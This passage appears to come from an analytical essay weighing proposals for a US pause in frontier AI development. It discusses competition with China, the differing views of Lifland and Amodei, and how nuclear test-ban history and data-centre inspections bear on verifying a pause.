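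If the United States is far ahead of China, it can pause for a few months and still be ahead, so a large lead is not a good reason to refuse a short pause. Competition with China is a much stronger objection to a pause of many years, because few people think the lead is that long.

Lifland accepts this but, unlike Amodei, concludes that an agreement with China is necessary, because he expects safety to take many years. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause before the negotiations, partly to convince China that it is serious. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, American firms would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. Amodei would also pursue coordination with China, and he welcomes the two governments' agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But he would have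 American developers keep working, at a slower pace, and would maintain export controls on advanced chips.

The history of nuclear testing offers some support to both men. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. But the same three countries had tried an informal moratorium in 1958, and it collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing on a huge scale.

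The 1963 treaty lasted partly because a country can detect an atmospheric explosion from thousands of miles away. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. AI training is more like an underground test, since it is hard to detect from a distance. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres are idle. Such a pause would be much easier to verify than a ban on AI research, which a few dozen people could continue in an ordinary office.

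Amodei is right that a long halt is infeasible at present, if only because the American president opposes one and no inspection system exists. It could become feasible later, since Amodei's own proposals for embedded evaluators and talks with China would remove some of the obstacles. One weakness of Lifland's plan is that nobody knows whether China's leaders would see an American pause as a sign of good faith or as a chance to catch up. If they used it to catch up, the United States would lose part of its lead, but with a pause of only a few months, it would at least learn this before the lead was gone.
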